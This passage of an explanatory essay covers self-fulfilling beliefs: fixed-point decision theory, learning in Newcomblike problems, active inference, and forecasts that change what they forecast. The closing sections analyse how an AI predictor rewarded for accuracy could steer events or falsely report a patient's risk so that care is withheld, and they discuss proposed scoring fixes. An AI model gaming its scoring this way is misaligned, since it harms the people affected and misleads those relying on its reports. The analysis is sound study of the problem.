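### Attractive and repulsive fixed points

Demski is more hopeful about some fixed points than others. A fixed point is attractive if repeated corrections bring nearby credences closer to it, and repulsive if they drive nearby credences away. For a smooth function of one credence, we can usually tell which it is from the slope at the fixed point. If the slope is between −1 and 1, each correction brings nearby credences closer. The robot's function has a slope of 0 at both 0 and 1, so these fixed points are attractive. Its slope at 1/2 is 1.5, so 1/2 is repulsive, and a correction moves a nearby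 credence to about 1.5 times its original distance from 1/2.

This affects which hypotheses profit as traders in a market like the one inside a logical inductor. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the robot goes left costs 90 cents, and the robot uses this price as its credence. The robot then goes left about 97% of the time, so a trader who buys tickets to push the price towards 1 dollar gains about 7 cents on each, on average. If the price is instead 49 cents, the robot goes left only 48.5% of the time, so a trader who buys tickets to push the price up to 50 cents loses half a cent on each, on average. Traders therefore make money by pushing the price towards attractive points and lose money by pushing it towards repulsive ones.

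Whether a fixed point is attractive depends on how we build the circuit. We could instead make 1/2 attractive and 0 and 1 repulsive. A credence of 0.95 might then send the robot left only 86% of the time. Corrections would lower its credence to 1/2, where it would earn an average of 7, although a credence of exactly 1 would still earn it 10. If the circuit copied the robot's credence, as in Leap, every credence would be a fixed point, but none would be attractive or repulsive. Demski considers wiring that is biased towards success, an idea from active inference, but objects that the wiring would then make the robot's decisions for it.

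### A news network that reports on bank runs

Demski's example of a harmful attractive point is Popular News Network, an imaginary broadcaster that forecasts how many banks will suffer runs each week. The network knows that its forecasts affect depositors. It follows the two rules of FixDT: it reports as accurately as it can, and if several forecasts would be accurate, it chooses the one with the fewest runs.

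The number of runs each week is about 5% higher than the network forecasts. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, so it corrects its forecast to 105 for the next week, and there are about 110. The number doubles in about fifteen weeks. A forecast of zero runs would be accurate, but this fixed point is repulsive, because any forecast above zero leads to a slightly higher number of runs. By correcting its forecasts, the network therefore moves steadily away from zero runs, which is the best outcome.

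The executives ask reporters to publish figures 10% below their honest forecasts. If the honest forecast is 105, they publish 94.5, about 99 runs occur, and the number keeps falling in later weeks. Demski objects that these figures are no longer really probabilities or forecasts. Viewers may learn about the policy and adjust the figures back up. If they read 94.5 as 105, there will be about 110 runs. Whether the bias works depends on whether depositors react to the published figure or to what the network really expects, and FixDT doesn't determine which of these counts as the network's belief.

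### Settling for the attractive points

A reviewer of *FixDT* asked what is so bad about choosing only among attractive fixed points, and sketched how an agent might then learn what it controls. We can picture the reviewer's example as two lamps. The agent controls one of them through its credences, and a fair coin controls the other. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. In the reviewer's version, the lamp it controls comes on with this probability, where p is the agent's credence that it will:

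f(p) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2p − 1)

This function exaggerates the agent's leanings, and its attractive fixed points are 0 and 1. At first, the agent's uncertainty about which lamp it controls keeps its credences closer to 1/2, and the highest fixed point for each lamp is about 0.68. If it adopts this credence for both, the lamp it controls comes on about 85% of the time and the other comes on half the time. The agent can soon tell from the record which lamp it controls, and its credence about that lamp can then rise towards 1. The reviewer adds that if the function made 0 and 1 repulsive, the agent would have only one fixed point at the start, so it would have nothing to choose between.

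The sketch shows that an agent can learn what it controls without a programmer telling it. But it works partly because f is extremely steep around 1/2, so even a small weight on the correct hypothesis produces a fixed point away from 1/2. If the lamp responded as the robot's wheels do, with probability 3p² − 2p³, the correct hypothesis would need more than two thirds of the weight to produce one. With a weight of 1/2, the agent's only fixed point for each lamp would be 1/2. It would then expect both lamps to come on half the time, and they would, so it would learn nothing, even though 0 and 1 are attractive fixed points here too. The robot that was stuck going right had the same problem. Going left was an attractive fixed point of its real circuit, but its uncertainty about the circuit kept it from getting close to that point.

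The best fixed point may also be repulsive. Suppose that Death, instead of a prize, waits behind one of the robot's doors, and chooses the left door with the same probability as the robot does. At a credence of 0 or 1 the robot is certain to meet Death, while at 1/2 it has an even chance of surviving. But with the smooth circuit 1/2 is the repulsive point, so an agent that considered only attractive points would have to choose 0 or 1 and would certainly die.

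### Testing credences one thinks are wrong

Another reader thought Demski was worrying too much. If doing a handstand under the full moon, with a burning banknote between your toes, would bring about utopia, you would never find out, because you have no reason to try it. We don't normally consider this a defect in your theory of rationality. Demski accepted that the cases are similar and said that such difficulties may be "just the way it is". The robot's case still seems more troubling to me, because the robot's leading hypothesis, with three quarters of the weight, correctly implies that it could go through the better door.

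The reader also suggested that the agent should explore. Demski replied that if an agent explores only credences it already regards as fixed points, it can't confirm a new one, and if it explores others, it breaks the epistemic constraint. The robot shows how much an agent can lose by obeying that constraint. Suppose the rival has a weight of 1/4, and the robot adopts a credence of 1 for a single run. It thinks this is too high, since its own b gives a chance of 7/8. But the real circuit sends it left with certainty, which had a chance of only 1/2 under the rival. The rival's weight therefore falls from 1/4 to 1/7, which is below 1/5, and a good fixed point appears at about 0.89. The robot can then obey the epistemic constraint again and will probably learn the rest, so one run with a credence it considered slightly inaccurate would almost certainly have been worthwhile.

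The reader then argued that an agent could find even repulsive points by checking the credences on either side. If the robot notices that its credence rises from just above 1/2 and falls from just below, it can infer a fixed point in between and try it. Demski doubted that a market would stay there. The robot would go left half the time, so a trader who kept the price at exactly 1/2 would make no reliable profit and would eventually go broke through bad luck. The reader answered that any trader who denied that 1/2 was a fixed point would make a false forecast there and lose money. Both could be right, since the trader could profit from those opponents while they lasted, but after that its wealth would depend on luck. Demski had compared repulsive points to something that drains willpower, which fits a person who can keep a resolution only with constant effort.

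### What learning from rewards can and cannot reach

A learner might avoid these difficulties by ignoring its credences and repeating whatever brings it the highest rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such learners in situations where the reward depends on the learner's policy (the probabilities with which it takes each action) as well as on the action it takes. In their example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, and other drivers can't tell which days these are, careful driving may prevent accidents without much delay. But drivers who know that such cars are always careful may cut in front of them.

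The learners are "value-based": they estimate the reward from each action, update the estimates from experience and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable. This means that every action the learner might take under the policy is among the best available, given that it has that policy. If settling on an action made it less attractive than another, the learner's estimates would come to reflect this and it would switch.

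The best policy may not be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the learner takes only the closed box with probability q. Taking only the closed box then pays 10q on average, and taking both boxes pays 10q + 5. Taking both always looks better by 5, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, which pays 5. A learner that always took only the closed box would get 10, but it would abandon this policy if it kept trying both actions and learned their values.

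A problem can also have several ratifiable policies that differ in value. Suppose the learner plays a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise, and its opponent always has the same policy as the learner. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A a third of the time are all ratifiable, with expected values of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively. A learner that has settled on B will rarely try A, and when it does, its opponent will almost always choose B, so A will seem worthless. Where the learner starts can therefore determine which policy it settles on, much as the correcting robot went right because it started at 0.4.

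Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's, implies that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards vary continuously with the policy. But the learner may never reach it. Bell and colleagues constructed a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. Whenever a typical learner gets near this policy, its experience drives it away, and its policy almost certainly never converges. Bell and colleagues left open what happens with other kinds of learner, such as policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly.

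Ratifiability and the epistemic constraint are both fixed-point conditions, but they exclude different things. In Newcomb's problem, an agent whose credences directly controlled its policy could accurately expect to take only the closed box, so FixDT would allow and recommend that choice. The difference between the conditions also means that one kind of agent can move towards a mixed policy while another moves away from it. In Death in Damascus, a learner's rewards move it towards an even chance of each city, as deliberation did for the man. A robot at the doors with the smooth circuit moves away from 1/2 because it adjusts its credence only for accuracy, not for survival. Bell and colleagues mention learners that estimate the reward of a whole policy instead of each action, which makes them similar to FixDT. These learners would in principle avoid the trouble with Newcomb's problem, but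 nobody yet knows how practical they are.

### Whether the best fixed point is an endorsed one

When the FixDT robot adopts a credence of 1, it seems to endorse going left. Its ranking of the prizes helped produce the belief it acts on. Unlike the agent that took the five-dollar bill, it also compared figures that don't depend on what it does. If the robot learned how its belief arose, it would have no reason to revise it.

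However, FixDT compares the value of everything that comes with a credence, including any payment for holding it. Like the comparing robot, the FixDT robot would accept a payment of 7 to be certain of going right, and it would then endorse the belief and its consequences only taken together.

Its figures are also only as good as its b. The robot that gave a rival hypothesis a quarter of the weight followed both rules of FixDT and went right. We can't say that it endorsed going right over going left, because its uncertainty had removed going left from the comparison. Similarly, a woman who thinks that only one employer would hire her may apply there willingly, but we can't infer from her application whether she prefers that job to others.

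If there is only one fixed point, the instrumental constraint has no effect, because there are no others to choose from. A FixDT agent will then hold the same credence as an agent that cares only about accuracy, and swapping the prizes will change neither agent's credence. This is appropriate for most of an agent's beliefs, since its preferences ought not to affect, for example, its credence that it will rain. But there can also be only one fixed point for a belief about the agent's own actions, and then its preferences don't affect that credence either.

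For example, the robot with the worn wheel would get 6.4 on average if it held a credence of 1, but its only fixed point is 0, so FixDT makes it go right and collect 4. Fatalism about the door is still false, but the robot can't accurately hold a credence that would steer it left.

One could object that the robot should hold the credence of 1 anyway and take the extra 2.4. A defender of FixDT can reply that if the robot adopts this credence because doing so would give it a 40% chance of going left, its real credence in going left is 0.4. If the circuit responds to that real credence, it will steer right, and the robot will gain nothing by pretending. If the circuit responds to a number the robot can set at will, the objection succeeds, but that number then works as a control, and the robot can keep its accurate credence elsewhere.

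A robot with only one fixed point may still be pleased with it. If the prizes behind the worn robot's doors were swapped, it would go right and collect 10, the most it could get. It might have chosen that fixed point even if it had had many to choose from. But it would also have gone right for 4, so its preference for the larger prize didn't affect where it went.

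## Active inference: action as the fulfilment of a prediction

The robot's credence moves its wheels because a designer connected the two. According to active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, something similar connects people's brains to their muscles. In this theory, the brain predicts what an arm would feel like if it had moved, rather than ordering it to move, and the body makes the prediction true.

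### From a predicted feeling to a movement

Suppose you expect to see a cup on your desk, and the desk is bare. The mismatch is a prediction error. You would normally remove it by ceasing to expect the cup, but you could also remove it by putting a cup there. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that bodily movement works in the second way. The relevant sense is proprioception, which tells us where our limbs are without our having to look. When someone reaches for a mug:

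1. The motor cortex sends down a prediction of how the arm would feel if the hand were at the mug.
2. Nerves from the muscles report their actual length to the spinal cord.
3. Cells in the spinal cord compare the two signals, and any difference makes the muscles contract.
4. The hand moves until the signals match.

The last two steps are an ordinary reflex. When a doctor taps below your knee, a muscle stretches, so its length no longer matches the prediction and your leg kicks. In conventional theories, the brain also has to work out which commands would get the hand to the mug, whereas in active inference it only has to predict what having the hand there would feel like.

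Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, connect this idea with the old explanation that people push a Ouija board's pointer because they strongly expect it to move. Such a person resembles the prophecy robot, since her expectation needn't come from anything she wants. Parr and his co-authors also explain that a "prediction" here can be about what one is feeling now. Such a prediction is false when the movement starts, so it is a self-fulfilling prophecy even by Merton's narrower definition.

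The brain could instead correct the false prediction and leave the hand where it is. Suppose the hand is 30 cm from the mug. If the reflex closes the gap nine times as fast as the brain revises its prediction, the hand moves 27 cm before its actual and predicted positions match. If the brain revises its prediction nine times as fast as the reflex closes the gap, the hand moves only 3 cm. In active inference, the difference depends on how much confidence, or "precision", the brain gives each signal. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* connects the start of a movement with "sensory attenuation", in which the brain gives less weight to incoming sensations, including those that would show the limb still at rest.

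According to *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, the theory needs this attenuation because it treats one state as both a belief and a desire. A single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding the mug. But people can monitor their movements as they make them, and they adjust a reach midway if something disturbs it. A defender could say that the attenuation is only partial. A system with a separate belief and goal would avoid the difficulty, since it could compare where the hand is with where it should be.

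### Whether the evidence shows a belief

Adams and his co-authors looked for evidence in anatomy. In the visual system, the nerve connections that carry signals up from the eyes differ from those that run back down, which they take to carry predictions. The motor cortex's descending connections should resemble the upward visual connections if they carry commands, and the downward ones if they carry predictions. Adams and his co-authors report that they resemble the downward ones.

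Parr and colleagues add evidence from illness. Patients whose inflamed nerve cells no longer signal limb position properly may make smooth, trembling movements when they hold out their arms and close their eyes. According to the theory, the brain's predictions are fluctuating without feedback from the limbs to constrain them. Damage to the pathways from the brain to the spinal cord makes reflexes brisker, which Parr and colleagues explain as too much precision. But they acknowledge that a shorter target length for the muscles could instead explain the stiffness that can follow a stroke.

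This evidence supports the idea that the brain sends down targets and that reflexes carry them out. It doesn't show that the targets are beliefs. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also acts on the difference between its setting and the room's temperature, but the setting isn't a belief about how warm the room is.

### Choosing a plan by its expected free energy

A reflex can carry out a movement but can't choose between two doors. For that, active inference has a planning version, which Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, set out in detail. The agent considers several policies, which here are sequences of actions. It has no reward to maximise. Instead, it has a preference distribution, P\*, which gives the outcomes it wants a high probability. For each policy π, it predicts the outcomes, Q(o | π), and calculates the policy's expected free energy:

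G(π) = Σ Q(o | π) ln[Q(o | π) / P\*(o)] − expected information gain

The sum measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones, and it is zero if they match. The other term favours policies that would teach the agent something. Torresan and colleagues divide it into two parts, one for whether the policy leads to clear observations and one for whether it improves the agent's model. The probability of a policy is proportional to exp(−G), so policies with a lower G are more probable. An extra 0.5 of expected information makes a policy about 1.65 times as probable as it would otherwise be.

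Suppose the robot's preference distribution gives 0.9 to the left door and 0.1 to the right. It will certainly get through whichever door it chooses, and it has nothing to learn. Then:

G(left) = ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, so exp(−G) = 0.9

G(right) = ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.303, so exp(−G) = 0.1

These already add up to 1, so the robot "predicts" with a credence of 0.9 that it will go left, based only on its preference for left.

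Whether the prediction is accurate depends on how the robot picks its action. If it picks at random with these probabilities, it goes left 90% of the time. Its credence is then accurate, but any other credence would have been too, as in Bob's leap across the chasm. The agents that Torresan and colleagues tested take the most probable action instead. A robot with that rule always goes left, so the accurate credence would have been 1. Its credence of 0.9 is too low, so it isn't a fixed point.

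The 0.9 also depends on how strongly the robot prefers left. In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, the value of an outcome corresponds to the logarithm of its prior probability, so priors of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right mean that left is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than right. If we treated the original prizes of 10 and 4 as values on this scale, the robot's credence that it will go left would be about 0.998.

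### Optimism, endorsement or confusion

It sounds like optimism to expect something because one would like it. But suppose the robot has the worn wheel, so that steering left takes it through the left door only 40% of the time. Its predicted outcomes for steering left are now 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a G of about 0.75. Steering right still has a G of 2.3. The robot now has three different numbers:

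| | Value |
|---|---|
| Preference for the left door | 0.9 |
| Credence that it will steer left | 0.83 |
| Credence that steering left will get it through the left door | 0.4 |

Its preference hasn't made it expect the wheel to slip any less. If it takes the most probable action, it steers left while expecting to slip. The earlier robot couldn't do this because its circuit used a single number for everything.

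A cruder way to turn preferences into predictions is to suppose that the desired outcome has happened and infer what one must have done. This really would be optimistic. Someone who supposes that she will be a millionaire next week may infer that she is about to buy a lottery ticket. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) contrasts this inference with methods for finding outcomes that are achievable as well as desirable. Active inference is meant to be such a method. An agent using it first predicts the result of buying a ticket, which is almost certainly a loss.

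So P\* seems closer to an endorsement than to a belief, although it is written as a probability distribution. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the agent's probabilities for hidden facts "belief-like" and its prior preferences "desire-like", and keeps the two separate. Preferences also don't seem to need this notation. According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), the related framework control as inference has a similar structure but introduces reward through an extra "optimality" variable, not through the probabilities of outcomes.

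The way researchers choose P\* also suggests that it isn't a forecast. Torresan and colleagues had four agents with different preference distributions navigate a grid. The distributions varied in how strongly they favoured the goal and whether they included intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their actions changed their position. If P\* were a forecast, it would have been natural to ask which distribution was most accurate.

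The notation does cause some confusion, however. Suppose we give the robot with good wheels a third option, a turntable that sends it left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. This matches P\* exactly, so its G is 0, lower than the 0.105 for going left. The robot will therefore choose the turntable over going through the door it prefers for certain. This makes sense only if 0.9 and 0.1 are a target to match, as *Active inference* (2019) describes them, rather than measures of how good the doors are.

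Another confusion arises once the robot has started moving. The full formula in Torresan and colleagues' paper makes a policy's probability proportional to exp(−G − F), where F is lower for policies that better explain what the agent has observed so far. Suppose the robot is halfway down a corridor, and what it sees is 20 times as probable under the policy of going right as under the policy of going left. The odds of 9 to 1 for left become 9 to 20, so its credence in left falls to 0.31 and it carries on to the right. That credence combines a reason for going left with evidence that the robot isn't going left, two things that Anscombe and Hampshire wanted to separate. A robot that also considered starting right and then turning back would turn back, because this policy explains the observations equally well and ends at the better door.

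*Active inference* mentions that an agent can also learn its preferences from experience. If the robot did this by counting, it might start as though it had already gone through the left door nine times and the right door once. If a fault then sent it right ten times, its preference for left would fall to 9/20, and it would start to choose right. It would then be the record robot again, with its record serving as its preferences.

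Some supporters of active inference think we don't need the distinction between belief and desire. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) answers the criticism that desires aren't beliefs by defining desire as a series of inferences that starts with the agent's feelings and ends with its confidence in particular policies. That may describe how brains produce desires, but the robot with the worn wheel still needs one number that falls when the wheel slips and another that doesn't.

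Real optimism would need an extension of the theory. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) provides one, for agents that have preferences about their own beliefs and weigh the appeal of a belief against a penalty for moving away from what they thought before. Such an agent could become more confident in the wheel just because confidence was pleasant, which Antill called a pragmatic reason.

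### The dark room

In active inference, an outcome's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and free energy is an upper limit on surprise that an organism can keep low. Critics have objected that an animal that wanted to avoid surprise would stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected would happen, until it starved. Real animals go out to look for food, and many explore even when they aren't hungry.

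The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the animal's model predicts. Adams and colleagues connect low surprise with staying within the physical limits that keep an organism alive. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.99 to being fed each day. A day with food then has a surprise of about 0.01, and a day without food has a surprise of about 4.6. If this animal stayed in a dark room with no food, every day would have high surprise. A mole, whose model predicts darkness, can stay underground as long as it finds worms there. The planning version offers a second reply, because its information-gain term gives even a well-fed animal a reason to look outside.

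The first reply works, but only because the animal's prediction, unlike an ordinary one, resists evidence as a preference does. After a month without food, a good forecaster would no longer assign a probability of 0.99 to being fed tomorrow. The starving animal has to keep "expecting" food, because otherwise hunger would no longer surprise it and it could settle down in the dark.

The reply also makes the theory hard to test by watching what animals do, because we could explain almost any behaviour by choosing a suitable P\* afterwards. According to *Active Inference*, when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is its beliefs, preferences or model, never its decision mechanism. Theories of utility have a similar problem. In both cases, the remedy is to find out what an animal prefers in one situation and use that to predict what it does in another.

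### An argument about planning and prediction

Yudkowsky (2025) discusses whether planning is a kind of prediction in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which explains how he stays sane although he expects AI to end the world. To get out of bed, he finds the part of his mind that stores his next movement, puts in an image of himself getting up, and lets the movement happen. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan because its purpose is to control his body. He doesn't raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up. He accepts that people can also get results by talking themselves into a self-fulfilling belief, since this overwrites the same stored plan, but he thinks it corrupts their beliefs for no good reason.

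Yudkowsky therefore accepts active inference's claim that brains use predictive machinery to send control signals, but he denies that this reveals anything deep about planning. He sees it as evolution reusing what was there, much as the body uses superoxide, a dangerously reactive by-product of metabolism, as a chemical signal. The chess computer Deep Blue kept prediction and planning separate, and it beat the world champion in 1997. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky compared equations that add prediction and planning together to a town sign that gives the total of the town's elevation, population and founding year.

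The joke is slightly unfair to G + F, because adding logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which is often the right thing to do. But this defence assumes that a preference is the logarithm of a probability, which Yudkowsky disputes.

One reader accepted his distinction for an agent with a handful of possible actions but not for one with a huge number. Someone writing a blog post can't compare every possible string of characters, so she has to decide on parts of it, such as whether to include an idea and whether to write for people like Alice or people like Bob. To choose her audience, she needs to predict whether the post will contain the idea. When she turns to the idea, she has to stop predicting and decide. The reader thought any intelligence might have to keep switching in this way, so it needn't be an accident of human biology. Another reader added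 that agents find it harder to predict themselves as they become more intelligent, so greater intelligence may not remove the need to switch.

Suppose a post for Alice is worth 10 with the idea and 2 without it, while a post for Bob is worth 5 with the idea and 6 without it. If the writer gives the idea a 30% chance of being in the post, writing for Alice is worth 4.4 and writing for Bob is worth 5.7. She chooses Bob, and then it makes sense to leave the idea out. Her low forecast has come true, and she has missed the best post. With two choices she could compare all four combinations, but with thirty there would be more than a billion.

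This shows that planning can depend on predictions about one's own plans, and that these predictions can be self-fulfilling, but not that planning and prediction are the same. The writer has to switch because "will the idea be in the post?" and "shall I include it?" call for different kinds of thinking. A chess program, for example, has to predict its own later moves to evaluate a move, and it makes these predictions by planning, working out which later moves would be best. But predicting that it will play a move never raises the program's evaluation of that move.

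### Credences biased towards success

Demski's objection to the news network's shaded forecasts of bank runs also applies to active inference. If an agent shifts its credences towards the outcomes it wants, those credences stop being calibrated, so things it considers 90% likely no longer happen 90% of the time. Its probabilities then lose the accuracy that makes them useful.

The bias could lead the robot with the worn wheel to plan badly. Suppose it can bring a key that it will need only behind the right-hand door. If it treated its preference of 0.9 for the left door as the chance that it will go through that door, it would probably leave the key behind. But if it steers left, it will go through the right-hand door, and need the key, 60% of the time.

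This objection has an answer in the planning version, because the robot also has the accurate figure of 0.4 and can use it to decide about the key. An agent that has only one number for both what it wants and what it expects can't do this. In the theory of movement, the prediction that the hand is already at the mug is such a number, and it is false until the hand arrives. This may do little harm if only the spinal cord uses the prediction and the movement takes less than a second. The bias does more harm when it lasts longer or when the agent relies on the same number for other decisions.

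## Predictors whose forecasts change what they forecast

A forecasting system affects the world if people act on its forecasts. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company is about to sell a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that stocks will rise if the machine predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall. The inventor replies that the machine is only an impartial observer. The intern answers that the machine will be able to predict how people react, so it will find several forecasts that would each come true, and something has to determine which one it gives.

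Lenders already face this problem with credit scores. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue that scores can create the financial distress they are supposed to indicate, because a bad score makes borrowing more expensive. Suppose a woman would repay a loan at 5% interest but not at 15%. The lender's software would be right whether it rated her safe or risky, because a safe rating would get her the 5% loan, which she would repay, and a risky rating would get her the 15% loan, on which she would default.

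A machine could make such prophecies without a detailed model of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a Predict-O-Matic that has only a rough, outside view of itself. If it believed that some forecasters are almost always right and that it was one of them, it could infer that whatever it predicted would happen. The robot that checked the stranger's perfect record made much the same inference.

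### Whether an accurate forecast exists

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a public forecast of a quantity can be accurate if the quantity has an upper and a lower limit and people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, as FixDT does. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) argues that these conditions often fail.

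Harel's main example is an economist whose theory correctly predicts the price of wheat. When the economist publishes it, growers come to believe its forecast of a low price. They plant less wheat, so the price rises and the forecast is wrong. Harel calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions were true before people believed them and false afterwards because people acted on them. A self-fulfilling theory goes from false to true in the same way. This definition compares two periods, so we don't have to guess what would have happened if nobody had heard the forecast. A lender could apply it by recording scores for a year without using them. If the scores predicted too many defaults that year but became accurate once they affected interest rates, the lender would have reason to suspect that using the scores was causing some of the defaults they predicted.

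People's reactions to a forecast can prevent it from being accurate even when nobody is trying to prove it wrong. A one-cent difference between $39.99 and $40 may make shoppers' reactions jump. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote has to be a multiple of 10%, so no forecast between those multiples can come true. The voter example seems less troubling for a system that reports probabilities, since a candidate's chance of winning can take any value.

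People also react creatively to forecasts. In another of Harel's examples, a physicist correctly calculates that no existing technology can stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth, and the announcement prompts an engineer to invent one that can. Harel concludes that accurate prediction is impossible in such cases, because nobody can foresee an invention. This may be too strong, since a forecaster could estimate the chance of an invention without knowing what it would be.

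Harel sees no comparable difficulty with self-fulfilling predictions because they can only help a forecaster to be right. But the lender's software could be right whether it rated the borrower a good risk or a bad one, and only the bad rating would ruin her.

### How a reward for accuracy can pay for steering

Rewarding Predict-O-Matic only for accuracy may not keep it impartial, because its forecasts can affect what happens. A scoring rule scores a forecast based on the forecast and the outcome. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error with lower errors counting as better scores, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. But this holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions (2025)*, most work on scoring rules assumes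 that it doesn't, and McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

Suppose Predict-O-Matic has to forecast whether a bank will fail. If it reports a probability of p, depositors react, and the bank fails with this probability:

r(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The only accurate report is 0.5. If the real probability is q, the expected squared error of a report p is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how far the report is from the truth, and q(1 − q) measures how hard the outcome is to predict. Three possible reports compare as follows:

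| Report | Real chance of failure | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The accurate report has the highest expected error of any the machine could give. Reporting 1 instead raises the expected error by 0.01 because the report is inaccurate, but lowers it by 0.16 because whether the bank fails becomes easier to predict. Reporting 0 works equally well, so the score gives the machine no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it. A small change in the chance of failure would break the tie. If that chance were 0.12 + 0.8p, the expected error would be 0.08 for reporting 1 and 0.12 for reporting 0, so the machine would score best by reporting 1, which would probably ruin the bank.

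*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses such cases with two terms from earlier work on machine learning. A report is performatively stable if no other report would score better in the world that this report produces. It is performatively optimal if no other report would score better when each is scored in the world it would produce. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. In the example, 0.5 is stable but not optimal, while 0 and 1 are optimal but not stable.

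A forecaster with less influence has a milder version of the same incentive. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.42 + 0.3p. The accurate report is now 0.6, but the report with the lowest expected error is 0.675, at which the bank fails about 62% of the time. Slightly exaggerating a nearly accurate report adds very little error, because the square of a small gap is tiny. But the exaggeration also makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the expected error by a larger amount.

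Oesterheld and colleagues generalize this beyond squared error. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if we pick r at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is almost never a report strictly between 0 and 1 that is both accurate and optimal. They also prove a limit on how inaccurate an optimal report can be. With squared error and two outcomes, its distance from the truth is at most the slope of r times its distance from 1/2. In the last example this limit is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, which is exactly how far the report of 0.675 is from the truth.

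Whether a real system would steer events depends on how its developers train it. If Predict-O-Matic only corrects each report to match how often banks failed after it, it behaves like the robot that cared only about accuracy. With the original r, a report of 0.9 leads to reports of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70, and eventually to 0.5. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways steering could still arise. A system might search for the report with the best expected score. Economic competition could have a similar effect, because customers who keep the systems with the best records will favour those that happen to make events more predictable.

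### Which accurate forecast a scoring rule selects

When there are only two possible outcomes and we know how steep r can be, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a different scoring rule under which every optimal report is as close to the truth as we like. But any such rule must punish the same small mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They compare one such rule to paying a human expert millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A machine trained with it might forecast badly where the penalties were small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, in a two-outcome model that allows for audits.

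With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy as small as we like for every r of a given steepness. In simulations with five outcomes and squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the distance between the optimal report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 across 948 randomly generated worlds.

Even perfect accuracy wouldn't settle the intern's question. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. A rule that secured accurate forecasts would make the AI favour either the lowest or the highest, depending on the rule's shape, regardless of the effect on depositors' savings. An AI that only corrected its forecasts would end up at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above.

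Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the correcting kind of AI could be safer, because it doesn't choose between accurate forecasts to achieve a goal. That would be reassuring if we feared what its goals might be. But if a town's bank collapsed because the forecasts happened to start at 65%, the people in the town might have preferred an AI that aimed for 10%. FixDT would aim for 10% if it had been given the right preferences.

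### Asking what would happen under each decision

Forecasts affect events through people's reactions, so one could try to remove their influence by asking what would happen under each possible reaction. Hudson shows that this can still leave the predictor another way to steer events. In his example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. A patient has a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. No single forecast can be accurate, because he gets the care only if the forecast is above 70%. Under squared error, the optimal forecast is exactly 70%, so he doesn't get the care and probably dies. The expected error of this forecast is 0.13, while that of any higher forecast is more than 0.41.

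Suppose the hospital instead asks for his risk with and without extra care, and chooses the option with the lower risk. If the system reports the true figures, 20% and 90%, he gets the care and the system's expected error is 0.16. If it falsely reports that extra care would raise his risk to 95%, the hospital withholds the care and judges the system only on its accurate forecast of 90%, with an expected error of 0.09. The false forecast carries no penalty because nobody tries the option it describes, as with the trader's bet against the ten-dollar bill.

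Hudson's solution uses two systems and scores each by how much better it does than the other. If both falsely report 95% for extra care, they tie. But if one reports the true figure of 20%, and the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast for each option, the patient gets the care. That system then has an expected error of 0.16 and the other has one of about 0.72, so the accurate report scores better. Neither system gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that would help the other just as much.

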